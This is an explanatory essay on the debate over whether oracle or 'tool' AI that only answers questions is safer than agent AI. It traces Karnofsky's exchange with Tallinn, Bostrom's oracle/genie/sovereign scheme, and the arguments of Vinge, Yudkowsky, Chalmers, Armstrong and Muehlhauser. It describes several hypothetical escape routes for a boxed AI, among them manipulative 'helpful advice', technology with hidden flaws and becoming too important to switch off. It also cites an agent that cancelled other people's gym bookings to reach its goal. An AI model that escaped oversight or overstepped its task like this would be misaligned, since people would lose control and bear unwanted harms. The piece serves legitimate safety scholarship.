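# Tool AI versus agent AI: the debate over whether a system that only answers questions is safe

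## What oracles, tools and agents are

An oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions. In the early 2000s, people who expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans began asking whether such a system would be safe, or at least much safer than one that acts for itself. The debate became much more public when Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, contrasted "tool" AI, which displays its results for a person to use, with "agent" AI, which acts on them. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends some of them to donors. The Singularity Institute, a small research charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked on how to give a very powerful AI good goals. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

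### A request for a cure

Suppose a doctor types into a very capable system: "Find a cure for this disease."

An oracle treats this as a question. It works out an answer, perhaps the structure of a molecule and a dose, prints it and stops. The doctor decides whether anyone makes the molecule.

A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, treats the doctor's request as a problem of choosing an action. Karnofsky had sketched the program in a few lines of code a year before his essay, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. They published the emails with notes of a call as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes. It then goes through the possible actions one at a time (synthesise this compound, try that vaccine), predicts the outcome of each from a fixed stock of data, scores the prediction,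 and keeps the action with the best score so far. After it has checked every action, the last line of the program reports the best one. In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky said the report should include the action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that also scored well. The doctor can reject the plan, or add a constraint and run the program again, much as a driver asks Google Maps for a different route.

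An agent can run the same loop as a tool, except that the last line carries out the winning action instead of displaying it. The agent orders the reagents, books the laboratory and recruits the patients, and it continues until the disease is gone, and possibly after that.

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, illustrated the difference with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent kills everyone, while a tool shows both plans to a person, who picks the cure. Armstrong did not expect real cases to be this simple, since the list of plans would be long and the plans hard to understand, but the example fairly represents why people found tools attractive.

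### Goals, searches and boxes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can solve problems in nearly all the fields in which humans can. A program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Karnofsky's essay instead used the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans "in every relevant way", and much of the argument about oracles concerns machines that capable.

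A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that a system can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. For the disease, it might add one point for every patient who recovers and subtract a hundred for every patient whom the treatment kills. A function that only subtracted points for remaining cases of the disease would give the highest possible score to an outcome in which all the patients had died.

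The term "utility function" caused trouble later in the debate. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool has no driving utility function of any kind, yet his 2011 code contains a variable named "utility_function". The two are compatible because the function in the code ranks hypothetical actions, and nothing in the program chooses what to print in order to raise the score in the real world. Karnofsky also pointed out that an observer could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, without that function being what makes the software run. Someone who says that a system "has a utility function" can therefore mean a scoring step inside a calculation, an outsider's description, or a target that governs everything the system does.

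Optimisation is a search through possibilities for one that scores high on some measure. A route planner that compares twenty roads and keeps the fastest is optimising. The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* extends the word to beliefs, on the grounds that an oracle could believe many things about a given question, very few of them correct, and needs some method to select the correct one. In this sense, even a system that only answers questions optimises, and its goal is to select correct beliefs. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a goal of matching answers to the facts brings the same dangers as a goal about how the world should be.

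An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps reach another goal. For example, a woman applies for a passport because she wants to visit her brother abroad. The worry about AI is that very different goals can lead to the same instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power. Tallinn put this to Karnofsky as a test for anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle. He asked what the oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. More hardware would presumably help, and Tallinn wanted to know what mechanism would prevent harmful side effects while the oracle worked on an answer.

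Boxing means limiting a system's physical and informational contact with the world. A simple box is a computer with no network connection and a single text screen. One proposal is to give the system a fixed energy budget for each answer, which an ammeter and a circuit breaker would enforce. It came from a commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), part of an online reading group about a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

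People often assume that an oracle sits in a box, and according to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, some treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as the same thing. They are separable. "Oracle" describes what comes out of a system and "box" describes what surrounds it. Engineers could box an agent that would act if it had the chance, and a search engine answers questions all day with no box at all. (Computer scientists also use "oracle" for an imaginary black box that solves some given problem instantly, which is a different idea.)

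### Oracle, genie, sovereign

Most writers start from the classification in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Bostrom, who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. As Grace (2014) summarises the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Tallinn passed the scheme on to Karnofsky in May 2011, while the book was still in preparation.

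A genie that receives the command "cure this disease" cures it and waits for the next command. A sovereign with a mandate to keep people healthy might find the disease without being asked about it, decide whether a cure was worth the effort, and then move on to something else. Both are agents in Karnofsky's sense, but they differ in who sets the next task. Despite the grand name, Grace notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, as would an artificial human.

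Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one. The LessWrong entry on genies tries to clarify it by requiring that each command have limited scope, so that a bounded amount of effort completes it. "Cure this patient" meets that requirement, but "Make sure that nobody ever catches this disease again" doesn't, because there is always some further precaution to take. A genie that accepted the second command would effectively have become a sovereign. The line between genies and tools can blur as well. Bostrom allowed for a genie that describes what it is about to do before doing it. Until the user tells it to proceed, such a genie looks a lot like Karnofsky's tool.

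The genie is probably the closest match for the AI agents that companies sell in 2026, and Raghavan and Schneier (2026) use the word for them in *AIs as Modern Genies*. In one of their cases, an agent got its user a place in a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. They attribute the problem to the gap "between wishes as stated and wishes as intended".

Karnofsky's tool differs from genies and sovereigns because it carries nothing out. Its difference from an oracle is less obvious, partly because people already used "oracle" in two senses. Some meant an AI with unrelated and possibly hostile goals, which its builders keep in a box and question. Others meant an AI whose utility function rewards it for answering well. Karnofsky said his tool was neither, since it is not trapped and has no desires, including any desire to be helpful. He had distinguished tools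 from oracles less sharply a year before, when he told Tallinn that he thought of his imagined system "as a form of Oracle".

Others disputed that tool AI was a new category. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, described it as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", meaning an oracle that answers with plans and does not rewrite its own code. Bostrom's book treats tools as a class separate from the other three and defines a tool as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". But he also says that an oracle could be either a tool in this sense or a goal-directed agent whose only permitted action is to answer.

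I̶t seems that the two words simply describe different things.

An oracle is defined by its output and a tool by what it lacks internally, so one system can be both, as Google Maps is. Grace suggests classifying systems on two scales instead: how far they act on a set of preferences, and how much say humans keep in what they do. This scheme includes what Grace calls an autonomous tool, which the usual picture of a tool leaves out. For example, a program might continually read scientific papers and write popular science books, without supervision and without steering towards any outcome.

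### Why a safe answerer would have mattered

As Karnofsky described it, the Singularity Institute's case for its work was roughly as follows. Somebody may well build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. It will have a utility function and enough power to reshape the world accordingly while humans look on. What humans value is a tiny part of what is possible, so a utility function designed without great care will leave most of it out, and the result will be the end of humanity or worse. Somebody therefore needs to work out in advance how to write a good one. The institute called such a function "Friendly", and nobody knew how to write one.

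This was urgent because of the expected "hard takeoff", a jump to far beyond human ability that happens too fast for people to react. Tallinn described such jumps as one-way transitions that nobody could correct or reverse, which would mean people had only one attempt at the utility function. He put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits.

With a safe question-answerer, people could ask for cures and reactor designs without giving an AGI a utility function to act on. If they never built an agent, they would not have to work out good goals for it. The EA Forum's *Tool AI* entry describes tools as a proposed "solution (or dissolution)" of the alignment problem. People could also build the agent later, with the question-answerer's help. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list message of December 2005, Bostrom suggested that a wise user could ask an oracle questions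 whose answers would make future steps safer. He added that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-transforming AI immediately. Karnofsky thought that a tool-AGI would probably be so useful for thinking about Friendliness that it would make all earlier work on the subject pointless.

The debate also had modest financial stakes for the institute, whose 2009 budget was $541,080. Its supporters had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it, and the possibility of tool AI was one of Karnofsky's main reasons for declining to recommend it.

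### Safe, buildable, and likely to stay that way

In June 2011 Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position. He wrote that, barring other disasters, Karnofsky must be at least 99% sure that three things would all hold: the first AGI will be a planner like Google Maps, it will have no side effects such as grabbing extra resources or giving manipulative answers, and nobody will use it to create another class of AGI. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% once he weighed other evidence. These figures are guesses and don't matter much. The breakdown is more useful, because each part needs a different kind of evidence and people have often argued about one as if it settled another.

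Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers at Bostrom's institute, were not confident that an AI would be safe even if it were a plain oracle. Their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* found that a system limited to answering questions still "presents considerable challenges". Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a powerful answerer would be very dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, since it would help that user get whatever they wanted. By calling tools safe, Karnofsky mostly meant the narrower claim that a well-intentioned user who lets other people check what they do has no reason to fear the system itself.

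Armstrong treats whether anyone can build such a system with general ability as a separate question. He thought that tools work very well for finding a route between two towns, that agents are much more useful for plans involving research and experiments, and that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development. In a discussion under *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), one commenter was surprised that AI had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted while remaining "extremely non-agentic". AI agents have spread since then, so the second half of that remark is out of date. The remark also concerned only what people could build, and a general system without goals might still give harmful answers.

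Whether people would keep a tool as a tool depends more on competition and convenience than on the code. Grace observes that a tool keeps a human involved in every decision, and that if humans are slow and scarce compared with machines, there may be strong pressure to remove them. Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument, in which rival teams build agents to gain power quickly, and he didn't dispute that some might try. He replied that programmers reckless enough to do so would hardly stop to use a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible precaution would be security measures to prevent them from launching an unsafe agent.

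## Early proposals for a machine that only answers

In 1965, before a superhuman machine that answers questions was called an "oracle", the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then rely on the machine's own advice to stay safe, which is close to what Bostrom suggested forty years later.

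Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, added some caution to Good's picture. He argued that people could constrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, examine their output and use it safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rejected this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

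### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. If the masters spend a week considering one message, the prisoner has about 19,000 years to prepare the next.

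Advice that "incidentally" frees the prisoner doesn't have to be bad advice. The prisoner might design a power station that works exactly as promised but needs its designer on an outside line to keep running. The masters could check carefully that the advice was helpful and still miss what else it did.

But this analogy is only a few lines long, and its most important part is the wish to leave, which readers supply by imagining themselves locked in a house. Vinge gave no reason why a machine should have that wish. A machine without it could think a million times faster than its makers and just give them better advice. Karnofsky later objected that writing on oracles generally assumed an agent in a box. The analogy also covers only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast. He believed a stronger kind was the better guide to the future, but admitted it was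 hard to say what it would be like.

Vinge had a separate objection to building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This argument applies whether or not the machine has goals of its own. He was much more hopeful about software that helps people think, but he worried that the decision-support systems of his day might be too "oracular". He wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user.

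### The "Passive AI" thread

The Alignment Forum credits Bostrom with the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. The idea was known on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, by December 2005, when a contributor, Michael Wilson, described someone else's proposal for a "passive AI" as rather like Bostrom's "preferred option".

Wilson was partly in favour. He had been studying ways to build an oracle and expected it to be very hard, but much easier than any of Yudkowsky's proposals for a Friendly AI. But he also considered an oracle "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around". According to the message Bostrom quoted in his reply, anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality as far as it can, using the asker as its intermediary.

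Suppose a shopkeeper asks an oracle for the plan that will raise next year's profits the most. The oracle searches through possible plans, prints the one with the highest expected profit and stops. If that plan involves overworking her staff until they leave, and she didn't mention that she wanted to keep them, she will lose them by carrying it out. The oracle has the same trouble understanding what people intend as an agent would, even though it isn't trying to escape or deceive anyone. Wilson called the problem only "marginally diluted" by having a person in the middle.

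Wilson also worried about who would ask the questions. He called it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle generally available, or even to let experts use one that the public knew about. He expected that some fool would soon ask it how to build a seed AI (an AI designed to improve itself repeatedly) to serve personal goals. He thought an oracle would probably reduce the overall risk of a Friendly AI project if sufficiently moral and cautious researchers built and used it in secret.

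Bostrom answered that "preferred option" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion. On misuse, he pointed out that it is also difficult to ensure that the best people build the first AGI. Whichever group ends up in control, whether the Singularity Institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations, still has to decide what to build. He thought an oracle's potential advantage was that its specification could be much shorter than that of Yudkowsky's proposal at the time. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and would then remake the world accordingly. Bostrom's oracle would have five seconds to move electrons in certain circuits and consult certain sources, and would then print ten pages giving the most accurate answer it could find.

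An engineer could measure most of those limits, unlike humanity's extrapolated wishes. But none of them restricts what the ten pages lead a reader to do, which was Wilson's point. Bostrom also made his case conditional on finding safe rules against what he called "rather crude failure modes", such as an oracle that converts the universe into computing hardware to answer better.

One of Bostrom's examples of a useful question partly meets Wilson's objection, although he didn't present it that way. He thought it would be nice to ask a superintelligence what would happen "if we did various things". People would come up with the action and the oracle would only forecast the result, whereas Wilson's warning was about plans, where the oracle selects the action. A shopkeeper who asks what would happen if she opened on Sundays exposes herself to much less of the oracle's search than one who asks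 for the best plan. She also benefits less, because she has to think of Sunday opening herself.

The thread also covered Yudkowsky's proposal for a "Last Judge", a person who would see the future an AI was about to bring about and could veto it. Bostrom replied that people who worried about giving someone that responsibility could ask the oracle how to handle it, and that using an oracle needn't put anyone in the judge's position.

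In 2012, people cited a 2007 email from Yudkowsky to Tim Freeman as evidence that "oracle" had long meant an AI whose goal is to answer questions.

### Yudkowsky on answering without wanting

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, published in August 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) responded to a suggestion he had often heard, that an AI which only answered questions wouldn't need to be Friendly because it wouldn't need any goals. He replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data, and choose one answer from all the possible responses. He also expected it to improve its own source code until it became powerful.

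He measured optimisation by how small a target a process can hit in a large space of possibilities. For example, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made up of 26 letters and a space. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and hardly any of the readable ones correctly answer a given question. A process that reliably finds a correct answer is therefore optimising strongly by his measure.

Yudkowsky argued that answering a question seems effortless because people don't notice the goals and skills involved. In his example, a person who hears "What time is it?" and replies "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal. But they implicitly wanted to answer, and did so by looking at a watch they had bought, using a skill of turning the head that they had learned as a crawling infant. People predict what another mind will do by using their own brain as a black box, so, he argued, they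 leave whatever they can't see in themselves out of their picture of the machine. Answering then looks like a separate ability that can exist without any goal-seeking behind it.

He reasoned that the goal of answering questions would lead to subgoals, such as choosing efficient strategies, acquiring information and improving code, and that these would have side effects. Natural selection optimised humans only for making copies of themselves, yet humans developed drives of their own and have altered much of the Earth's land. People who propose schemes for safe AI tend to picture only what they intend to happen. A naive oracle might instead fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because the answers would be fast and need few resources.

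A Friendly AI would foresee the results of its actions and avoid those that people would reject. Yudkowsky asked in the essay whether an oracle would do the same for its answers, and warn its users if they were about to lose something they valued. If it wouldn't, he argued, people would be using merely human judgement to direct powers that no human could have invented, much as politicians can launch nuclear weapons that they could never have designed. If it would, he couldn't see why it needed human questioners, since it would already know what they ought to ask. He added that any oracle able to answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already contain a solution to the whole problem of Friendliness.

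That last step applies only to an oracle that can answer that particular question, and a chemist could still get a lot of use out of one that can't.

Finally, Yudkowsky criticized the suggestion that builders give the AI a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any other effect. He pointed out that thinking is a physical event. A spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on things outside the room, and chaotic physics can magnify a tiny disturbance into a large one. Suppose every option *a* has some probability *p(a)* above zero of causing a forbidden effect. Its expected utility is then *p(a)* × (−∞) plus some finite amount, which is −∞ whatever *a* is. All the options tie, so the utility function gives the AI no reason to choose one over another.

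He admitted that the proposal was silly, but he had heard people make it and thought it revealed a general mistake. People see a world already divided into objects and noticeable events, so "no effects except by answering questions the way the programmers meant them" sounds to them like a simple instruction. But physics contains no such category, and a superintelligence might divide the world up quite differently.

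Yudkowsky wrote that giving an AI the goal of only answering, and having it work as its builders imagined, was "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", though he did not claim that oracles were impossible. In the discussion below the essay, he said he reconsidered the concept every year or so and asked himself how much safety it would provide, because Bostrom thought it might be important and he didn't disagree with Bostrom lightly. He thought the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have to do all of the theoretical work.

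### Searching and wanting

The argument from search does not establish that an oracle has goals about the world. A chess program also hits a very small target, since it examines millions of continuations to find one good move. But it searches only chess moves, so it never considers bribing the opponent. Yudkowsky wrote that people can quibble about terminology so long as they accept that the optimisation pressure is there. The terminology matters a lot here, because "goal" first means the thing a search selects for and later means something the system tries to bring about outside the computer. The essay gives no argument for moving from the first meaning to the second.

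Such a step is most likely to occur among the subgoals. "Acquiring information" might mean opening one file instead of another in a fixed library, which is part of a calculation, or getting somebody to build a telescope, which is a plan about the world. Which of these an oracle does depends on what its search ranges over, so knowing that it searches isn't enough to tell. The same is true of improving its code. Yudkowsky made a better point here, that an oracle might modify itself a billion times in a row and must still only answer questions at the end. A limit that held in the original program might not survive in its successors. But this only affects oracles that rewrite themselves, and an engineer could decline to build one.

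Yudkowsky's argument against the "no effects" goal also works against a builder who tries to write the limit into the system's preferences, but a builder might instead restrict the system's options. A chess program needs no penalty for knocking over the table, because it has no option to do so. As of 2008, neither Yudkowsky nor the people proposing oracles had shown whether such a restriction would hold for a machine that reasons about everything, including its own hardware.

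His argument about consequences seems stronger than any of these, and it doesn't assume that the oracle has goals. If a machine selects an answer only for how well it meets the question as typed, and the person asking can't follow the reasoning, then nobody has checked what other effects the answer will have. Wilson made essentially this objection in 2005. It applies most strongly to requests for plans and much less to requests for facts.

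### Chalmers and the leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers considered confinement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which uses "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human. One way to constrain an AI+ is through its values. According to a LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, he thought that an AI+ developed by extending human brain emulation would at least start with something like human values, and that programming friendly values in directly might also be feasible.

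Chalmers's other approach was to create the AI inside a simulated world and watch what it does. Ideally the world would be "leakproof", with no information passing in or out. But he recognised that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because nobody could observe it. Observing it lets information out, and a sufficiently intelligent system might learn enough about its makers to influence them. He didn't expect a virtual world to hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but he still favoured starting with one, so that people could study early systems before deciding whether to allow them more contact with the real world.

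An oracle is harder to confine than Chalmers's simulated creatures because its whole purpose is to send information to people who intend to use it. But Chalmers's pessimism about confinement, like Vinge's, concerned a system that tries to escape.

### The case for oracles from Bostrom's institute

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were the most sympathetic to the proposal, though they didn't think oracles were safe. Armstrong wrote in an undated draft, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, that a superintelligent AI could not be considered safe merely because it was in a box. It could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, which would tempt even the genuinely altruistic. It could also supply brilliant technology with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off.

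Armstrong cited role-plays from 2002 as evidence that people are vulnerable to persuasion. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and talked the other player into releasing him in three out of five attempts. Later experiments on machine persuasion are better evidence than a handful of games.

Armstrong nevertheless thought oracles worth pursuing, for two main reasons. The first was that imperfect precautions still help. A machine that can only talk has fewer ways to cause harm than one that also has access to a factory. On this basis he called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right if we compare an AI in a box with the same AI outside it, but it doesn't follow that an oracle is safer than the Friendly agent Yudkowsky wanted to build, which would look after the consequences of its own actions. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which comparison matters, and that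 depends on how likely anyone is to succeed in building a Friendly agent.

His second reason was that people with different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, but any of them who wanted an oracle would ask for one that stayed in its box and answered questions accurately. Armstrong said colloquially that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters for a safe AI but not for a safe oracle. He then estimated the difference in difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A full account of a group's values would take a very long program. An oracle needs no such account, so he concluded that a safe general AI was "many orders of magnitude harder" than a safe oracle, though he advised readers not to take the estimate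 too literally.

Agreement between Hitler and Gandhi does not show that a safe oracle is easy to build. They would also agree on "obey my commands", which describes a genie, and few people in the debate thought a safe genie was easy to build. Their agreement also covers only the design. Each would want his own oracle to answer everything and the other's to refuse many questions, so an oracle that is safe in Armstrong's sense would serve either man equally well.

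The word "accurately" is also less simple than it seems. If someone asks how to minimise the number of human deaths from now on, an accurate answer is to prevent all further births, since everyone born will eventually die. To rule out that answer, the oracle has to know something about what people value, which makes its description longer.

Armstrong himself ran into this problem when he discussed rules for confining an oracle, because such a rule has to specify what the oracle is. That presumably includes the physical machine, any exact or slightly modified copy of its code, any other code that behaves in much the same way, and any collection of programs that together produce the same behaviour. The rule also needs a correct notion of time, because an AI that could redefine time could evade restrictions that depended on it. Telling an oracle to stay in its box therefore requires a lot of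 description, though probably less than describing the whole of human values.

Armstrong proposed testing an oracle's honesty with questions that people could solve for themselves, given enough time. After the oracle had answered, testers would pick a thousand of its answers at random and verify each one exhaustively. He thought this would give a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness. If all thousand were correct, standard statistics would put the error rate on such questions below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An oracle that gave one false answer in ten thousand could still pass, and that answer might do harm if the question was important. The test also leaves out questions that people could not solve for themselves, which are the ones that those who most want an oracle are asking.

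Armstrong expected the biggest gains to come from work on the oracle's motivations. He described this work as a kind of reverse ethics, in which people know roughly how they want the oracle to behave and have to find motivations that would produce that behaviour. Teaching a machine to behave safely by reward is much easier than writing down a utility function for safe behaviour, but checking what the machine has learned is much harder. Armstrong conceded that a complete solution to the motivation problem would amount to a Friendly AI. His position is quite close to Yudkowsky's, except that he thought partial progress was worth having because other precautions could partly make up for an incomplete solution.

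*Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, treats the same subject at greater length. Its three authors examined a range of ways to confine and control an oracle and found weaknesses in all the main kinds. They wrote only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, a slightly more cautious claim than the draft's "strictly safer".

### Muehlhauser's taxonomy

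In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, published *A Taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, based on an old draft by the researcher Daniel Dewey. It defines true AIs as goal-directed agents and argues that one serving as an oracle must therefore have goals. The oracle also interacts with the world by receiving questions and giving answers. An intelligent enough agent could have a large effect through those channels alone, so it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones. Anyone who could build such an oracle could build a Friendly AI directly instead.

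The other branch of the taxonomy contains systems that provide information and have no goals. Muehlhauser informally divided them into three kinds. An advisor takes in data about the world and works out what people ought to do. He considered this as hard as the whole Friendliness problem because deciding what people ought to do involves all of human values. A question-answerer takes in data and a specific question. It is hard to keep separate from an advisor because someone can always ask it, "What ought we to do?" A predictor takes in data and returns a probability for each way the data might continue. It looks like the most harmless of the three, though Muehlhauser thought that even a predictor could be dangerous if it were very powerful, because people respond to predictions.

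The taxonomy includes machines that answer questions and have no goals, which Yudkowsky's opponents had been asking for since at least 2008. Muehlhauser called this branch "oracular non-AIs" because his definition of AI excluded systems without goals.

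## Karnofsky's tool AI and the exchange with the Singularity Institute

On 10 May 2011, Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, to find out whether the institute's work was likely to be useful. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. During the call, Karnofsky described a system that answers questions but has no goals, ten months before Muehlhauser's taxonomy allowed for such systems.

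Much of the call was about whether anyone knew enough to help. Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei said there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky then brought up oracles. If people could design a computer to calculate what the world would look like after various possible actions, he saw no reason why it should be infeasible to have it report this information instead of acting on it.

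Tallinn replied that the calculation would also have to be safe, and that this would be very hard to ensure if the system could inspect and rewrite its own source code. Karnofsky took this as a further assumption in the institute's case, which required a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence and required that leap to come from a computer rewriting its own code.

### A leap without self-improvement

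Two days later, by email, Karnofsky described a different kind of leap. Once people had worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers overtook humans at it practically overnight by carrying out procedures that humans already understood, only faster and more reliably. If people came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, a computer could overtake them at prediction too, even if it was never allowed to rewrite itself or acquire more hardware. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered this. The next day he sent back three ways it could turn out.

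The oracle might be unable to predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware. In that case, Tallinn thought, it wasn't really more powerful than its creators and there would be no takeoff. Or it might predict those effects better than its developers could and then make the changes, which is the runaway self-improvement that the institute feared. Or it might be able to improve itself but be held back by some protective mechanism.

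Karnofsky saw nothing to hold back, because he was picturing a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and then prints the prediction. Tallinn accepted the point and reworded his scenario, so that an oracle might leave itself unchanged simply because it lacked any "drive" to do otherwise. He still considered such an oracle unstable, since somebody could easily attach a small program that acted on its answers. He also thought runaway improvement was more likely, because the easiest way to build a superintelligent program is to have its early versions help develop the later ones.

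In these emails Karnofsky also conceded that misuse was a serious risk, and called his two-line program "an enormously dangerous entity". He worried most about a person using it to gain control of the world. He later wrote that if he owned such a program and were unethical, he would skip self-modification and go straight to superweapons. He expected that the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win.

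He thought a theory of Friendliness couldn't help with this danger, because a greedy user would have no interest in applying it. Tallinn largely agreed, but pointed out that someone trying to take over the world with such a machine could also destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question. He added that research on Friendliness might still help by making it more likely that somebody built a Friendly AI first.

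### The program, line by line

Tallinn next objected that it was hard to mark off a class of AIs that maximise nothing. An oracle implicitly maximises the probability that its answer is true, and pretty much every AI system contains parts whose explicit job is to maximise something. Karnofsky said that people connected with the institute had repeatedly put this argument to him, and that it had never made sense to him except for programs that rewrite their own code or collect their own data. On 18 May he wrote out his imaginary program so that Tallinn could point to the dangerous line. Slightly simplified, it runs:

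```
score = build_score(request)
best_score = lowest possible
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = score(outcome)
        best = action
report(best)
```

Suppose a driver types "fastest way to the airport, no tolls". The function `build_score` turns her request into a scoring rule, such as one that subtracts one point for each minute of travel and 100 for a toll. Karnofsky assumed that this function would interpret what a speaker wants about as well as a person does.

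The list `possible_actions` contains three routes: the motorway, the ring road and the road through town. `predict` uses stored maps and traffic records to estimate the journey time and any toll for each one. It returns 35 minutes and a toll for the motorway, 48 minutes for the ring road and 55 minutes through town. The scores are −135, −48 and −55, so the ring road has the highest score.

Finally, `report` draws the ring road on a map. Karnofsky wanted this function to break an action into its parts and show predictions for different times and assumptions. The driver could then see that paying the toll would save her 13 minutes and change her request.

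An AGI version would have the same structure but would accept requests such as curing a disease or, in Karnofsky's example, becoming powerful. Its data and list of actions would be fixed. He thought that only `predict` would have to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers. He imagined `predict` as the human method of making predictions, running on much better hardware with far more data.

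Karnofsky asked which functions Tallinn was worried about, and Tallinn picked the predictor. A month later, Tallinn called the predictor "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky answered that to compare courses of action, a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of each one without performing it. He argued that people do this safely in their heads, and that computers already evaluate complicated formulas on complicated data without interfering in the world.

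That is a good answer if somebody has already written the formula, but it is less convincing if the predictor has to work out for itself how to solve a hard problem. Tallinn meant to probe this second case with his question about P and NP.

Karnofsky also seems to have been wrong to expect that people would build the predictor by first understanding general intelligence and then programming it. He argued that a computer could learn chess by trial and error because a programmer can simulate chess perfectly, but that learning general intelligence that way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He also said that even the superhuman chess programs of the time owed much more to humans writing the right algorithm than to machines teaching themselves from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman chess from the rules alone. Language models have since acquired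 a wide range of abilities from training on text, without anyone first formalising what those abilities consist of. Their developers understand only part of how they arrive at a prediction, which makes it harder to rule out Tallinn's worry by reading the code.

### Tallinn's dilemma

On 26 May Tallinn told Karnofsky he suspected that the proposed tool was either a narrow AI or actually an oracle. If it was a narrow AI, it was safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. If it was an oracle, it seemed safe only because they were imagining it at work in a narrow domain.

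Karnofsky had given Tallinn some reason to think a tool AI would be narrow. He had written that such a system could easily be intelligent enough to cure every disease and create all-powerful weapons, yet be unable to improve its own predictive algorithm. In June Tallinn inferred that it couldn't program as well as people do, and therefore couldn't predict what individual people would do, since some of them are programmers.

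Karnofsky didn't accept that this made it narrow. He argued that evolution had developed the human predictive algorithm over millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that even a much greater intelligence might not be able to improve on it without a similar process. He added that people can't predict a given insect very precisely, despite being much smarter than it. Tallinn countered that human thinking evolved recently and is therefore probably unpolished. He also argued that evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than good reasoning. Karnofsky eventually gave a substantial probability to each possibility.

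Karnofsky had a second answer that didn't depend on winning that argument. Even if the system could usefully reprogram itself, its owner could choose not to have it do so. Tallinn replied that for any AGI at or above human level, reprogramming itself "will clearly occur to it as a possible action". In Karnofsky's program, though, a possible action is an entry in a list. If "rewrite the predictor" had the highest score, the program would print that suggestion and stop. Karnofsky said the system might suggest getting more hardware or building another AGI, but he could find no function in it that would carry out the suggestion.

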